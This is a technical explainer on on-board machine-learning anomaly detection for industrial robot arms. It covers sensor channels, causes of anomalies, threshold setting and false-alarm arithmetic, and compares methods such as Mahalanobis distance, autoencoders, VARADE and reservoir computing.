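# Machine-learning anomaly detection on board robots: assurance, drift, adversarial robustness and who is responsible

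## Robots, their sensor data and the parties who build and run them

An on-board anomaly detector is a small machine-learning model that monitors a robot's sensor signals while the robot works and raises an alarm when they deviate from their normal pattern. Engineers use these detectors to catch worn gears, dropped parts and light collisions early. The model runs on-device, meaning on hardware inside or attached to the robot, so it can detect anomalies without a network connection.

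Running anomaly detection on the robot shortens the time to an alarm and cuts the data the robot has to send elsewhere, but it leaves other questions open. Is the model fit for its stated use, and can anyone document that (model assurance)? Does it keep working after a permanent change in the data or in what counts as normal (drift)? How well does it work when someone manipulates its inputs, training data or files (adversarial robustness)? Can the people who receive an alarm find out which signals contributed to it (attribution)? Someone has to do this work, and several firms are involved in building and running a factory robot.

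### What a robot records

An industrial arm is a chain of joints, each with its own electric motor. A controller, the computer that runs the robot's program, sends every joint a target position many times a second. Sensors measure each joint's actual position, speed, motor current and temperature. Current matters because it rises and falls with the motor's torque, or turning force.

In *FactoryNet* (2026), a large collection of robot recordings, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues list the signals of two common robot arms. The UR3, a small six-joint arm from Universal Robots, reports target and measured joint positions and speeds, motor currents, temperatures, the force at the tool, and status codes such as the safety mode. KUKA's KR10 also reports motor torque, but the interface they used gives no joint speeds. Controllers also send messages about the robot's task. The recordings in *Detecting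 Faults during Automatic Screwdriving* (2021), for example, include flags that mark when the arm returns home, tightens a screw or loosens one. Measuring vibration often requires an extra sensor. In *High-Frequency Sensor Signals from a One-Year Long Accelerated Wear Test* (2025), Moore and Sawyer used retrofitted accelerometers, current sensors and thermometers on a KUKA arm while one joint swung back and forth at full speed, day and night, for 13 months. During that time, the arm had an oil leak and underwent a set of controlled crashes.

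Each measured signal is a channel. Channels recorded together at regular instants form a multivariate time series, a table with one row per instant and one column per channel. The columns are kept together because the relations between them carry information. *Variational Inference for On-line Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2016) points out that a torque that is normal in one position of the arm is anomalous in another. A fixed limit on torque alone would miss this anomaly.

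For example, a six-joint arm in a factory cell, the bounded workspace around a robot, lifts metal parts off a conveyor and sets them in a tray. Each joint supplies four channels (position, speed, motor current and temperature), for a total of 24. The controller samples each channel 1,000 times a second, so the detector receives 24,000 numbers a second. The detector bases each decision on a window, the most recent stretch of samples. A half-second window holds 500 rows of 24 values, or 12,000 numbers.

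A thousand samples a second is more than some robots deliver or some detectors need. The car-factory robots in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026) delivered only five samples a second, too few to follow the arm's movements closely. For *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications*, Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues (2023) recorded 130 signals at 500 samples a second from a six-joint arm that moved a can off a conveyor. Their detector improved as they raised the rate from 10 to 50 samples a second, but gained almost nothing beyond that.

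### Four causes of unusual data

An anomaly, in the definition of Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, is "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They make this exact with probability. Write $p^{+}(x)$ for the density of normal data at the point $x$, that is, how thickly normal operation populates the neighbourhood of $x$. The anomalies are then the set

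$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^{+}(x) \le \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is a cut-off small enough that normal operation seldom lands in the set. For a robot, $x$ is usually a whole window. A motor current that is ordinary during a lift is odd while the arm stands still, which makes it what Ruff and colleagues call a contextual anomaly. A run of readings can also be anomalous as a group though each one alone looks fine.

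This definition does not require harm or a particular cause. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, stress that a robot can behave anomalously many times without ever failing. At least four kinds of event can push the example arm's data out of the normal region.

A gripper losing a part in mid-move is one example of a fault. Brockmann and colleagues staged this with a can. The fourth joint's torque sensor showed a short oscillation and then a lower load, while the joint's position, speed and motor current showed no visible change.

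A permitted change of task can look like a fault. When a plant switches to a heavier part and loads a new program, the robot's currents no longer match the old recordings, even though everything works as intended. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their own method, since reprogramming the robot makes the stored reference for normal behaviour obsolete. Methods that look for sparse data also tend to misclassify rare operations as mechanical faults. Even research datasets can label normal operation as anomalous. One of the 27 "anomaly types" in *FactoryNet* is a normal phase in which the robot loosens screws, included only to match an older dataset.

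Cold weather and slow wear can both change a robot's sensor data. On a cold morning the grease in the joints is stiff and the motors draw more current. Brockmann and colleagues let their robot warm up for half an hour before each recording to keep such effects out of the data, but a robot in an unheated factory hall can still show them. Wear acts over months. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues followed 21 robots for up to three years. Five broke down, and the torque data of a failing joint moved out of the region it had occupied in its first three months.

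An attacker on the plant network changes the part weight stored in the controller, so the arm compensates for a load that is not there.

A detector cannot identify the cause of an anomaly. Petersen and colleagues produced one of their faults, a wrong payload weight, by leaving a false value in the controller's settings. A technician's mistake and an intruder's edit could each put the same value there. The motors would respond in the same way, so the detector would receive identical positions and currents in both cases.

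Research on other software-controlled machines supports this. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks of solar panels, batteries and similar small power sources. Anomaly detectors in these networks could flag abnormal behaviour but not identify its cause, so the team combined physical measurements with software logs and an analysis of how data flowed through the control program. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) placed one detector at the controller and another at the machine. They proved that comparing the two can separate faults from attacks that falsify data, and tested the method in simulation. The inability to identify causes therefore applies to a single detector with a single stream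 of readings, and extra information can overcome it. For the example arm, that information would be a record of program changes, a maintenance log, temperature readings from the hall and network logs.

The distinction matters because each cause needs a different response. A lost part requires stopping the arm, a new task requires refitting the model, and wear requires scheduling maintenance. If the cause is an intruder, restarting the arm with the same settings does not fix the problem.

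### From a score to an alarm

Engineers fit the detector to normal data because nobody has examples of every fault. A newly installed robot has no recorded faults, and as Brockmann and colleagues note, even a collection built up later can never be guaranteed to cover everything that might happen. Engineers record the robot while it works properly and adjust the model until it describes those recordings well. The model then turns each window into an anomaly score, a number that grows as the window looks less like the recordings. How it computes the score depends on the type of model. When the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

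Brockmann and colleagues fitted their model to 948 normal runs and tested it on 419 further normal runs and 755 runs with staged anomalies of 12 types. Many anomalous runs scored far above any normal run, but the two groups overlapped in the middle range, so no threshold could sort every run correctly. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms. They recommend first deciding what rate of false alarms is acceptable, then using the scores of normal data to set the threshold.

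The acceptable error rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. Suppose the example arm works around the clock and its detector classifies one window of sensor data per second, or 86,400 a day. Suppose also that 10 of those windows contain a real anomaly, and that the detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the normal windows.

| Measure | Meaning | One day of the example arm |
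|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | share of normal windows that raise an alarm | 864 of 86,390, or 1% |
| Miss rate | share of anomalous windows that raise no alarm | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Recall | share of anomalous windows that raise an alarm (one minus the miss rate) | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Precision | share of alarms that point to a real anomaly | 9 of 873, or about 1% |

Even a false alarm rate of 1% means an alarm every minute and a half, nearly all of them wrong. Staff would stop checking them within a shift. Gupta and colleagues report from earlier research that high false alarm rates lower operators' trust in robots. For about half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01%, which still means eight or nine false alarms a day.

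Research papers mostly report another figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked anomaly scores higher than a randomly picked normal case. A value of 1 (or 100%) means perfect separation, and 0.5 (50%) is no better than random guessing. The best model of Brockmann and colleagues averaged 93.6%, with 100% on runs with a cable tied to the arm and 84.7% on collisions with hanging cables.

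They chose the AUROC because it does not depend on a particular threshold or on how common anomalies are. This makes it good for comparing methods but poor for planning a shift. If the number of anomalous windows rose from 10 a day to 10,000, the example detector's AUROC would stay the same, while its precision would rise from about 1% to over 90%.

Detection performance also depends heavily on the choice of channels. Using the same can-moving robot, Petersen and colleagues trained one kind of model to predict the arm's measurements from the commanded motion, and used the size of the prediction error as the anomaly score. Predicting the torque sensor readings gave an AUROC of 94.8%. Predicting the controller's estimate of motor torque gave 82.8%, and predicting joint position and speed gave only 61.3%, since a joint under the wrong load still goes very nearly where the controller sends it.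 Adding channels did not help. A model that predicted motor torque from all 124 remaining signals reached 76.2%. These results come from one dataset and one model design, so the ranking may differ on other machines. The example arm has motor current but no torque sensors, so it is probably closer to the 82.8% case.

### The hardware on the robot

The smallest onboard computers are microcontrollers, cheap single chips that combine a processor with a little memory. Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi (2025), in *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection*, put the usual memory for this kind of work at under 100 kilobytes. One window of data from the example arm, at four bytes per number, fills 48 kilobytes, and the model needs space as well. An engineer using such a chip has to shorten the window, sample less often or replace raw readings with summaries such as averages.

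Benmachiche and colleagues report that simple statistical checks fit in under 10 kilobytes, and that isolation forests, which are built from random decision trees, need under 160 kilobytes and under 50 milliseconds per decision. Small neural networks can run on microcontrollers if engineers store their numbers at reduced precision. Larger networks need a board such as the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, or the Jetson Nano, which adds a GPU for doing many calculations in parallel.

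Processing speeds reported in research depend on the hardware used. Brockmann and colleagues report that their best model processes one run in 13.1 milliseconds, but they measured this on a high-end desktop graphics card, which would not be mounted on a robot arm.

### Who supplies, builds and runs the robot

Four parties build and run the example cell. A component supplier makes a chip, a sensor, the detection model or other software for it. The robot maker builds the arm and its controller. The system integrator buys these parts and combines them with a gripper, a conveyor and a program into an installation for one task. The operator is the organisation that uses the installation day to day, here the factory owner. Safety standards follow a similar division. The first part of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, is for robot manufacturers and the second is for system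 integrators, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. RIA (2019), a robotics trade association in the United States, issued a separate report for users.

One firm can fill several roles. A large manufacturer may integrate its own robot cells or develop its own detector, and one of the three researchers behind the car-factory study works for Renault.

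Each party knows or controls something that the others don't. The robot maker decides which signals leave the controller. On a KR10 with the interface that Petersen and colleagues used, the example detector would lose its six speed channels unless someone calculated them from position. A supplier that sells the same model to many customers knows how it performed on its own test data but has probably never seen this cell. The integrator knows the weight of the parts, the speed of the program and where the cables run. Only the operator's staff are there on a cold morning or when somebody loads a new program.

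## How a detector on the robot turns sensor readings into an alarm

Software on the robot turns sensor readings, such as a motor's current, into an alarm on an operator's screen in six steps. It aligns the readings to a common clock, scales them, divides them into time windows, scores each window, checks each score against a threshold, and raises an alarm if enough recent scores exceeded the threshold. Researchers write mostly about scoring, the step that uses the machine-learning model, but a mistake in any other step can make the alarms unreliable even when the model is good.

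### Clock, scale and window

Collecting readings can interfere with the robot's movement. In *VARADE*, Mascolini, Gaiardelli and colleagues (2024) monitored a seven-joint KUKA arm on a small production line. Querying the robot more than five times a second disturbed its controller and made the arm stutter. They therefore fixed a motion sensor to each joint, which sent 200 readings a second over a serial cable, and added an energy meter, whose readings took a longer route over Ethernet. Together, the sensors and meter provided 86 channels of data.

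Readings that travel by different routes arrive with different delays, so the software has to align them in time. Suppose a joint's commanded position reaches the detector 10 milliseconds before its measured position. While the joint turns at 90 degrees a second, the two appear to differ by 0.9 degrees, even if the joint is following its command perfectly. The difference disappears when the arm stops, so it looks like a mechanical fault that occurs only during motion.

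This kind of timing affected detection in *FactoryNet*, which trained a detector on simulated data and tested it on a real UR3 with a changed payload. The detector worked well on motor current. Its AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 on the gap between commanded and measured joint position, but rose to between 0.76 and 0.79 once the simulation copied the timing of the real recording software. The result covers one fault on one robot, but the physics of the fault was the same in both tests.

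Missing readings cause a similar mismatch. In a stored recording, an engineer can fill a gap by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. A live detector doesn't have the next reading yet, so it must wait or repeat the last value. If the gaps in the training data were all filled with straight lines, a repeated value may look abnormal.

Scaling comes next, because a temperature of 40 degrees would swamp a speed of 0.5 radians a second in any score that adds up squared differences. The usual remedy is to standardise each channel,

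$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the normal recordings. These two numbers have to stay fixed afterwards. Software that kept recalculating them from live data would gradually scale a slow fault away. A channel that hardly ever moves has a tiny $s$, and dividing by it turns harmless flicker into an enormous value. Mascolini and colleagues instead mapped each channel's minimum and maximum to −1 and 1, a method in which a single spike in the recordings squeezes all ordinary readings into a narrow band. They also had to treat angles separately. A joint that turns past 180 degrees jumps to −180 in the data, so they converted orientations to quaternions, a four-number description that avoids the jump.

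Scaling doesn't always help. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three factory tasks, found no gain and left it out.

The software then cuts the stream into windows, because a single force reading means little on its own. *AnoF-Diff* (2025), which concerns robots that use tools, notes that force and torque signals need several time steps to capture how a contact develops. The best window length has to be found by testing. In one failure that Grambow and colleagues staged, a workpiece was shifted from its expected place while the robot tried to plug in a cable. Windows of 500 samples, or one second of data, gave an AUROC of 0.78, while windows of 50 and 100 samples gave less than 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

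Long windows, however, dilute short events and blur their timing. A knock lasting 20 milliseconds fills 4% of a half-second window. If the model's error is ten times the usual during the knock, the average error over the window rises by only 36%. *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (2026), on rocket engines, found that shorter windows located the start and end of an anomaly better, and that backward-looking windows kept flagging an anomaly after it had ended. It addressed this by comparing them with forward-looking windows. A detector on a running robot has no future data, so a half-second window can keep an alarm on for up to half a second after the cause has gone.

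### Distance from normal, worked through

The simplest score that takes relations between channels into account is the Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936. Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, robust, and accurate anomaly detection for multivariate time series*, build an industrial detector around it. From normal data an engineer estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ of all channels and their covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, a table of how strongly each channel varies and how each pair varies together. The squared distance of a new reading $x$ is

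$$D^2(x) = (x-\hat\mu)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\hat\mu).$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ gives a deviation less weight in directions where normal data vary more.

Take two channels of the example arm, the motor currents of the second and third joints. Both joints bear the weight of the part, so the currents rise and fall together. After standardising, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.95. For two such channels the formula reduces to

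$$D^2(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = 0.95.$$

The denominator is $1 - 0.9025 = 0.0975$. Now compare two readings, one with both currents two standard deviations high and one with the first high and the second equally low:

$$D^2(2,2) = \frac{4 - 7.6 + 4}{0.0975} = \frac{0.4}{0.0975} \approx 4.1,$$

$$D^2(2,-2) = \frac{4 + 7.6 + 4}{0.0975} = \frac{15.6}{0.0975} = 160.$$

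If the normal readings follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, the chance that $D^2$ exceeds a value $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. Setting this to 0.001 gives $t = -2\ln 0.001 \approx 13.8$, the limit for one false alarm in 1,000 readings. The reading (2, 2) is well below this limit, but (2, −2) is far above it because the two currents differ by 4. In normal operation, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, so a difference of 4 is nearly 13 standard deviations out. Separate limits of three standard deviations per channel would accept both readings, since each current is only two standard deviations from its mean.

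The figure of 13.8 assumes that normal readings follow a bell-shaped distribution. Tonini and colleagues plotted five randomly chosen channels from a production line for paper and nonwoven fabric, and none came close to that shape even in fault-free data. The calculation also assumes that the true correlation is 0.95. If it were 0.8, perhaps because the recordings covered only one kind of part, about 7% of normal readings would exceed 13.8, some 75 times the intended rate. Finally, the calculation uses one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole work cycle. These describe neither lifting nor resting well, because the currents in each form a separate cloud of points. Fitting a separate pair for each stage of the cycle often helps and takes little extra work, provided the controller reports the stage.

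With many channels, $\hat\Sigma$ may have no inverse. The paper line had 119 channels, and some combinations of them barely varied, so $\hat\Sigma$ was close to having no inverse. Tonini and colleagues remove redundant channels by their variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a channel's variation that the other channels predict. In the two-current example, though, the factor is $1/0.0975 \approx 10.3$, just above the common cutoff of 10. Applying that cutoff would remove one of the two currents, and with it the only evidence that (2, −2) is abnormal. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$ makes it invertible while keeping both channels.

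### Random cuts and learned boundaries

An isolation forest makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It consists of many decision trees, and each tree repeatedly picks a channel at random and cuts its range at a random value, until every training window sits alone. A window in a sparsely populated region needs few cuts. The score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts that isolate $x$, and $c(n)$ is the average to expect with $n$ training windows. Scores near 1 mark windows that a few cuts isolate. Benmachiche and colleagues call the method the default choice for the smallest chips, but add that it handles patterns over time badly and struggles when anomalies come in clusters. Since every cut concerns one channel, a broken relation such as (2, −2) also shows up only indirectly.

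Ready-made software often takes a "contamination" value, the share of the data to treat as outliers. Mascolini and colleagues set it to the recommended 0.1 for their comparison, which did not affect the AUROC because that measure does not depend on the threshold. But on the example arm, a threshold that flags a tenth of all windows would raise over 8,000 alarms a day.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data instead. It keeps some of the training windows $x_i$, called support vectors, and computes

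$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2} - b,$$

which is negative when $x$ resembles too few of them. Fitting determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$, while the engineer chooses $\gamma$, which governs how close counts as similar. The boundary can take almost any form, but the memory adds up. An engineer who allows 1% of 100,000 training windows to fall outside the boundary ends up with at least 1,000 support vectors. At 48 kilobytes per window that makes 48 megabytes, far beyond a microcontroller. Summarising each window in a few dozen numbers first brings this down, as do the approximations that Benmachiche and colleagues review. Nearest-neighbour methods, which score a window by its distance to the most similar normal windows, have the same problem in a worse form because they keep all the training data.

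### Rebuilding the window

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a window and then rebuilds it. An encoder $f$ turns the window $x$ of $N$ numbers into a short code, a decoder $g$ turns the code back into a window, and the score is the average squared difference:

$$\hat x = g(f(x)), \qquad e(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2.$$

Training on normal data makes $e$ small for normal windows. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network keeps what normal windows have in common and should reconstruct a window with a different structure poorly. Grambow and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which adds a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. For the plug-in task, it compressed each window of 1,100 numbers (100 samples from 11 channels) into a code of 15 numbers.

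The same design detected some failures very well and missed others. In the plug-in task, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on four of the five failures. In the screwdriving task, a missing screw gave 0.52, no better than chance. In the polishing task, sandpaper of the wrong grit gave 0.14, so the anomalous data tended to score lower than the normal data. Grambow and colleagues attribute this to the forces in normal polishing, which vary so much that they hide the effect of the wrong paper. More training data didn't reliably help. Training on ten demonstrations of the plug-in task gave a higher AUROC (0.86) than training on all twenty (0.78), possibly because some demonstrations were of poorer quality.

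A detector can miss small faults because training minimises the average error over the whole window, which rewards getting the broad shape right. Wani and Sarangi (2026), in *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, show single-channel examples in which brief, slight deviations are hidden by an otherwise good reconstruction. They split the signal into slow and fast components with a wavelet transform and compute an error for each, so a fault confined to the fast component stands out there even if it hardly changes the total. Nogami, Tamura and Tanaka (2025), in *Federated Learning with Reservoir State Analysis for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, raise the opposite concern that the error also grows when a normal signal is noisy or when the network reconstructs poorly, so a high score does not necessarily mean the robot is faulty.

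### Predicting the next reading: VARADE

Forecasting models predict a measurement and use the prediction error as the anomaly score. The torque regression in *FactoryNet* is a simple example. It predicts six motor torques from 18 commanded positions, speeds and accelerations, one instant at a time. It separated runs with a wrongly switched motor from normal runs almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.2%) and did nearly as well on runs with extra weight on a joint (95.8%), but scored only 71.8% on lost cans and 67.6% on collisions with cables. The last two are brief events, and the model has no readings from other moments to put them in context.

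VARADE, designed by Mascolini and colleagues, takes in the last 512 samples of every channel, about two and a half seconds at 200 samples a second. It passes them through eight convolutional layers. Each layer combines neighbouring time steps in pairs, which halves the length of the series, from 512 steps at the input to 2 after the last layer. The halving keeps memory traffic low, and memory traffic usually limits the speed of such networks on small computers. The number of features per time step doubles every two layers, from 128 to 1,024. A final linear layer outputs a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for each channel at the next time step.

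An ordinary forecaster would now wait for the actual reading $y$ and measure how far off $\mu$ was. Mascolini and colleagues found that a network small enough for the robot forecast too poorly for this to work. They discard the mean and use $\sigma^2$ itself as the anomaly score, on the theory that the network will be less certain when something is wrong. The training loss has two parts:

$$L = \frac12\left(\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + \lambda\cdot\frac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\right).$$

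The first part penalises the network for predicting a small variance when its error is large, and for predicting a larger variance than necessary. If the mean squared error in a given situation is $\varepsilon$, the first part alone is smallest when $\sigma^2 = \varepsilon$, so the variance becomes an estimate of the network's own error. The second part, with weight $\lambda$, pulls the prediction towards a standard normal distribution. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance that minimises the sum is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 0.1 for an error of 0.01, so it still rises with the expected error, but less than proportionally.

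The method's weak point is unfamiliar data. Mascolini and colleagues say the second part of the loss makes the network report high variance when it is unsure. But both parts of the loss apply only during training, on normal windows, so they don't determine the output for a window unlike those. Because a neural network can be confident and wrong, the evidence that the method works on unfamiliar data has to come from tests.

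To evaluate VARADE, the team recorded 390 minutes of the arm performing 30 actions, then 82 minutes in which a person interfered with its movement 125 times to imitate collisions. VARADE reached an AUROC of 0.844, ahead of an autoencoder (0.810), a recurrent forecasting network (0.719), nearest neighbours (0.718), a forecaster built from decision trees (0.655) and an isolation forest (0.629). It also ran several times faster than the autoencoder on the same small computers. This is good evidence for one arm and one kind of anomaly. The comparison did not include the same network scored by its forecast error, so it is unknown how much using the variance helped.

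Forecasting is also limited because the future of even a normal signal is partly unpredictable. In *Reconstructive reservoir computing for anomaly detection in time-series signals*, Kato, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) expected that reconstructing a past normal signal would be easier than predicting a future one, and their method detected anomalies better than forecasting-based methods.

### Reservoir computing

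Kato and colleagues used a reservoir, a recurrent network whose connections someone sets at random and never trains. At each time step it mixes the new channel readings $u(t)$ with its own previous state:

$$r(t) = (1-\alpha)\,r(t-1) + \alpha\tanh\big(W_{\text{in}}\,u(t) + W\,r(t-1)\big).$$

Here $r(t)$ is a list of perhaps 64 numbers, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W$ are the fixed random matrices, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old readings fade. The reservoir's state at any moment depends on many earlier readings, so the detector doesn't need to store a window of them.

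The Mahalanobis Distance of Reservoir States (MDRS) applies the distance from the worked example to $r(t)$ instead of to the raw channels. Nogami and colleagues give the steps. The engineer runs normal data through the reservoir, adds up the products of the states, inverts the result once, and scores each new state:

$$\Phi = \sum_t r(t)\,r(t)^{\top}, \qquad P = (\Phi + \delta I)^{-1}, \qquad D^2(t) = r(t)^{\top} P\, r(t).$$

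The small constant $\delta$ guarantees that the inverse exists. For simplicity, the method assumes that normal states average to zero. Because $\Phi$ is a sum and not an average, scores shrink as the training data grow, so the threshold has to be set from the scores themselves and not at a fixed limit like 13.8. Training consists of adding up products, so the robot could continue it after installation.

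Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, simplified the method in two ways. They replaced the random matrix $W$ with a ring in which each of the 64 units passes its value to the next. Each time step then needs only a shift of 64 numbers instead of the 4,096 products in a multiplication by a 64-by-64 matrix, and the chip no longer has to store the matrix. They also computed the distance once, from the final state of a recording, instead of at every step.

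They tested both changes on sound recordings of toy cars, a standard benchmark for tiny devices. The ring made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.873 against 0.878 for random connections, each averaged over 50 random reservoirs. Scoring only the final state raised these figures to 0.897 and 0.901, close to the 0.903 of the benchmark's autoencoder. This probably helped because the reservoir starts from zero, so its early states contain little information about the recording and make an averaged score less accurate. When they fed in one sound frame at a time instead of five stacked together, the reservoir still scored 0.906 while the autoencoder fell to 0.810, which is consistent with the reservoir supplying its own memory.

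Final-state scoring will need more thought on a robot. A worn toy car presumably sounds wrong from start to finish, but an arm may drop a part in the first second of a long cycle, and the trace of that drop may be faint by the end. With the settings Angioli and colleagues chose for 64 units, each step keeps 99% of the previous state, not counting what the ring feeds back, so the first frame's direct trace shrinks to about 14% after 195 steps. A continuous stream also has no final state, so an engineer would have to score at intervals, such as at the end of each movement.

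### When a simple method is enough

*FactoryNet* collects results on the can-moving arm that give a sense of how much added complexity helps. All the methods below learned from the same normal runs.

| Method | How it scores a run | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | distance to the most similar normal run | 77.5% |
| Principal component analysis | the part that the main linear patterns of normal data can't express | 80.0% |
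| Torque regression, 24 channels | error in predicting torque from commands | 83.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | reconstruction error | 85.2% |
| Recurrent variational autoencoder | reconstruction error | 86.7% |
| Hidden Markov model | improbability under a model that switches between hidden stages | 87.4% |
| MVT-Flow | improbability under a neural network that models probability density | 93.6% |

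The hidden Markov model, a statistical technique from the 1960s, beat both autoencoders. MVT-Flow justified its complexity by scoring almost 14 percentage points higher than linear analysis. But the torque regression gains nearly as much from a better signal. With torque sensors it reaches 94.8%, which is higher than MVT-Flow's score using 130 channels. A plant that can afford torque sensors may not need MVT-Flow.

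Other comparisons are just as mixed. On the toy-car recordings, a trained recurrent network (0.753) did worse than a simple clustering method (0.781), and only the reservoir and the autoencoder met the benchmark's target of 0.85. Tonini and colleagues report that their procedure, built from the Mahalanobis distance and other textbook statistics, was faster and more accurate on eight public datasets than the methods in a large review. They were testing their own method, but the review had found no method that was best in every case.

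For an arm that repeats one program and whose channels relate to each other in a roughly fixed way, the sensible starting point is a Mahalanobis distance for each stage of the cycle, plus plain limits on temperature and current. Benmachiche and colleagues point out that such statistics run in constant time and that people can read them, which matters in critical equipment. A learned model becomes worth its memory and testing effort when the relations change continuously with the arm's position or speed, when the order of events matters, or when staged faults show that the simple score misses expensive ones. Running a small detector all the time and a larger one only when the first reacts saves power, but the larger model then cannot catch anything the small one misses.

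### Setting the threshold

Most models have no formula like $e^{-t/2}$ that gives the threshold, so the engineer sets it from the scores of normal data. If the acceptable false alarm rate is 0.1%, the threshold is the score that 0.1% of normal windows exceed. These windows should not be the ones used for training. A neural network fits its training data better than new data, so the training windows' scores are too low, and a threshold based on them would cause far too many false alarms in service.

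A common shortcut sets the threshold at the highest score in the normal data. Grambow and colleagues do this for each channel separately, and Tonini and colleagues offer it as one of two options. The false alarm rate then depends on the amount of data. If normal scores keep behaving as before, a new one exceeds the highest of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. One hour of recordings from the example arm, at one window per second, gives 3,600 scores and so about 24 false alarms a day. A single glitch that produces an unusually high score in the recordings also raises the threshold permanently.

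The other option of Tonini and colleagues, peaks over threshold, uses the whole upper end of the scores. The engineer picks a high level $v$, fits a curve to the amounts by which scores exceed it, and extrapolates to rarer events:

$$\tau = v + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{q\,n}{n_v}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

Here $q$ is the target false alarm rate, $n$ is the number of scores, $n_v$ is the number of scores above $v$, and $\beta$ and $\xi$ describe the scale and heaviness of the tail. The formula can use fewer than 100,000 windows to estimate a threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 windows, as long as the fitted tail also describes scores higher than those observed.

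Setting a separate threshold for each channel creates more chances for error. With 24 channels, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 2.4% if their errors are independent. On a robot they aren't, so the true figure is hard to guess. *M2AD* (2025) addresses this by merging the sensors' errors into one global score and calibrating a single threshold for sensors that depend on one another. It was tested on 130 machines in an Amazon warehouse.

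Even a model that separates anomalies well from normal data can perform poorly if its alarm threshold is badly set. When someone pushed the robot's wrist during the plug-in task, the scores from Grambow and colleagues' model separated the disturbance from normal data almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounds to 100%. Yet with thresholds set from normal data, the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was only 54%. A threshold tuned on examples of that same disturbance gave 99%. In live use, small changes in the robot's starting position caused false alarms. The team suggests varying the threshold with the stage of the task, since forces fluctuate more during contact than in free movement.

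An engineer can set the false alarm rate using normal data alone, but estimating the miss rate requires real or staged faults. Choosing a threshold also requires an estimate of what each error costs. Suppose the low threshold of the example arm gives 864 false alarms and 1 missed window a day, and a higher one gives about 9 false alarms and 4 misses. If checking a false alarm costs €5 and a miss costs €500, the low threshold costs €4,820 a day and the high one about €2,040. If a miss costs €5,000 because a dropped part jams the conveyor, the low threshold costs €9,320 a day and the high one about €20,040. The two thresholds cost the same when a miss costs about €1,400, so the same arm running the same model can need different thresholds in factories where misses cost different amounts.

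### Several high scores in a row

In the last step, the detector raises an alarm once it has counted a set number of high scores. If 1% of normal windows exceed the threshold and the detector waits for three in a row, the false-alarm rate falls to one in a million, provided the windows are independent. On the example arm, that would mean one false alarm about every 12 days instead of 864 a day.

Scores from successive windows are rarely independent. Overlapping windows share most of their samples, and the same cold grease can affect even windows that don't overlap. *Multi-View Clustering-Based Outlier Detection for Converter Transformer Multivariate Time-Series Data* gives an extreme case from power transformers, where the hydrogen level had a correlation of 0.65 with the level three days earlier. If each high score on the example arm had a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another,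 the rule requiring three high scores in a row would still be met 216 times a day. An engineer should therefore measure the rule's effect on a long recording of normal operation rather than calculate it from the rate for single windows.

Waiting for three anomalous windows in a row also delays the alarm and misses some anomalies. If the detector has a 90% chance of catching each anomalous window, again independently, it has a 73% chance of catching three in a row. An anomaly that lasts only two windows is too short to trigger the alarm. Tonini and colleagues describe a related filter that replaces each reading with the median of its neighbours, which removes brief sensor noise. This suits faults that last for minutes, but could erase the short torque oscillation that signals a lost can.

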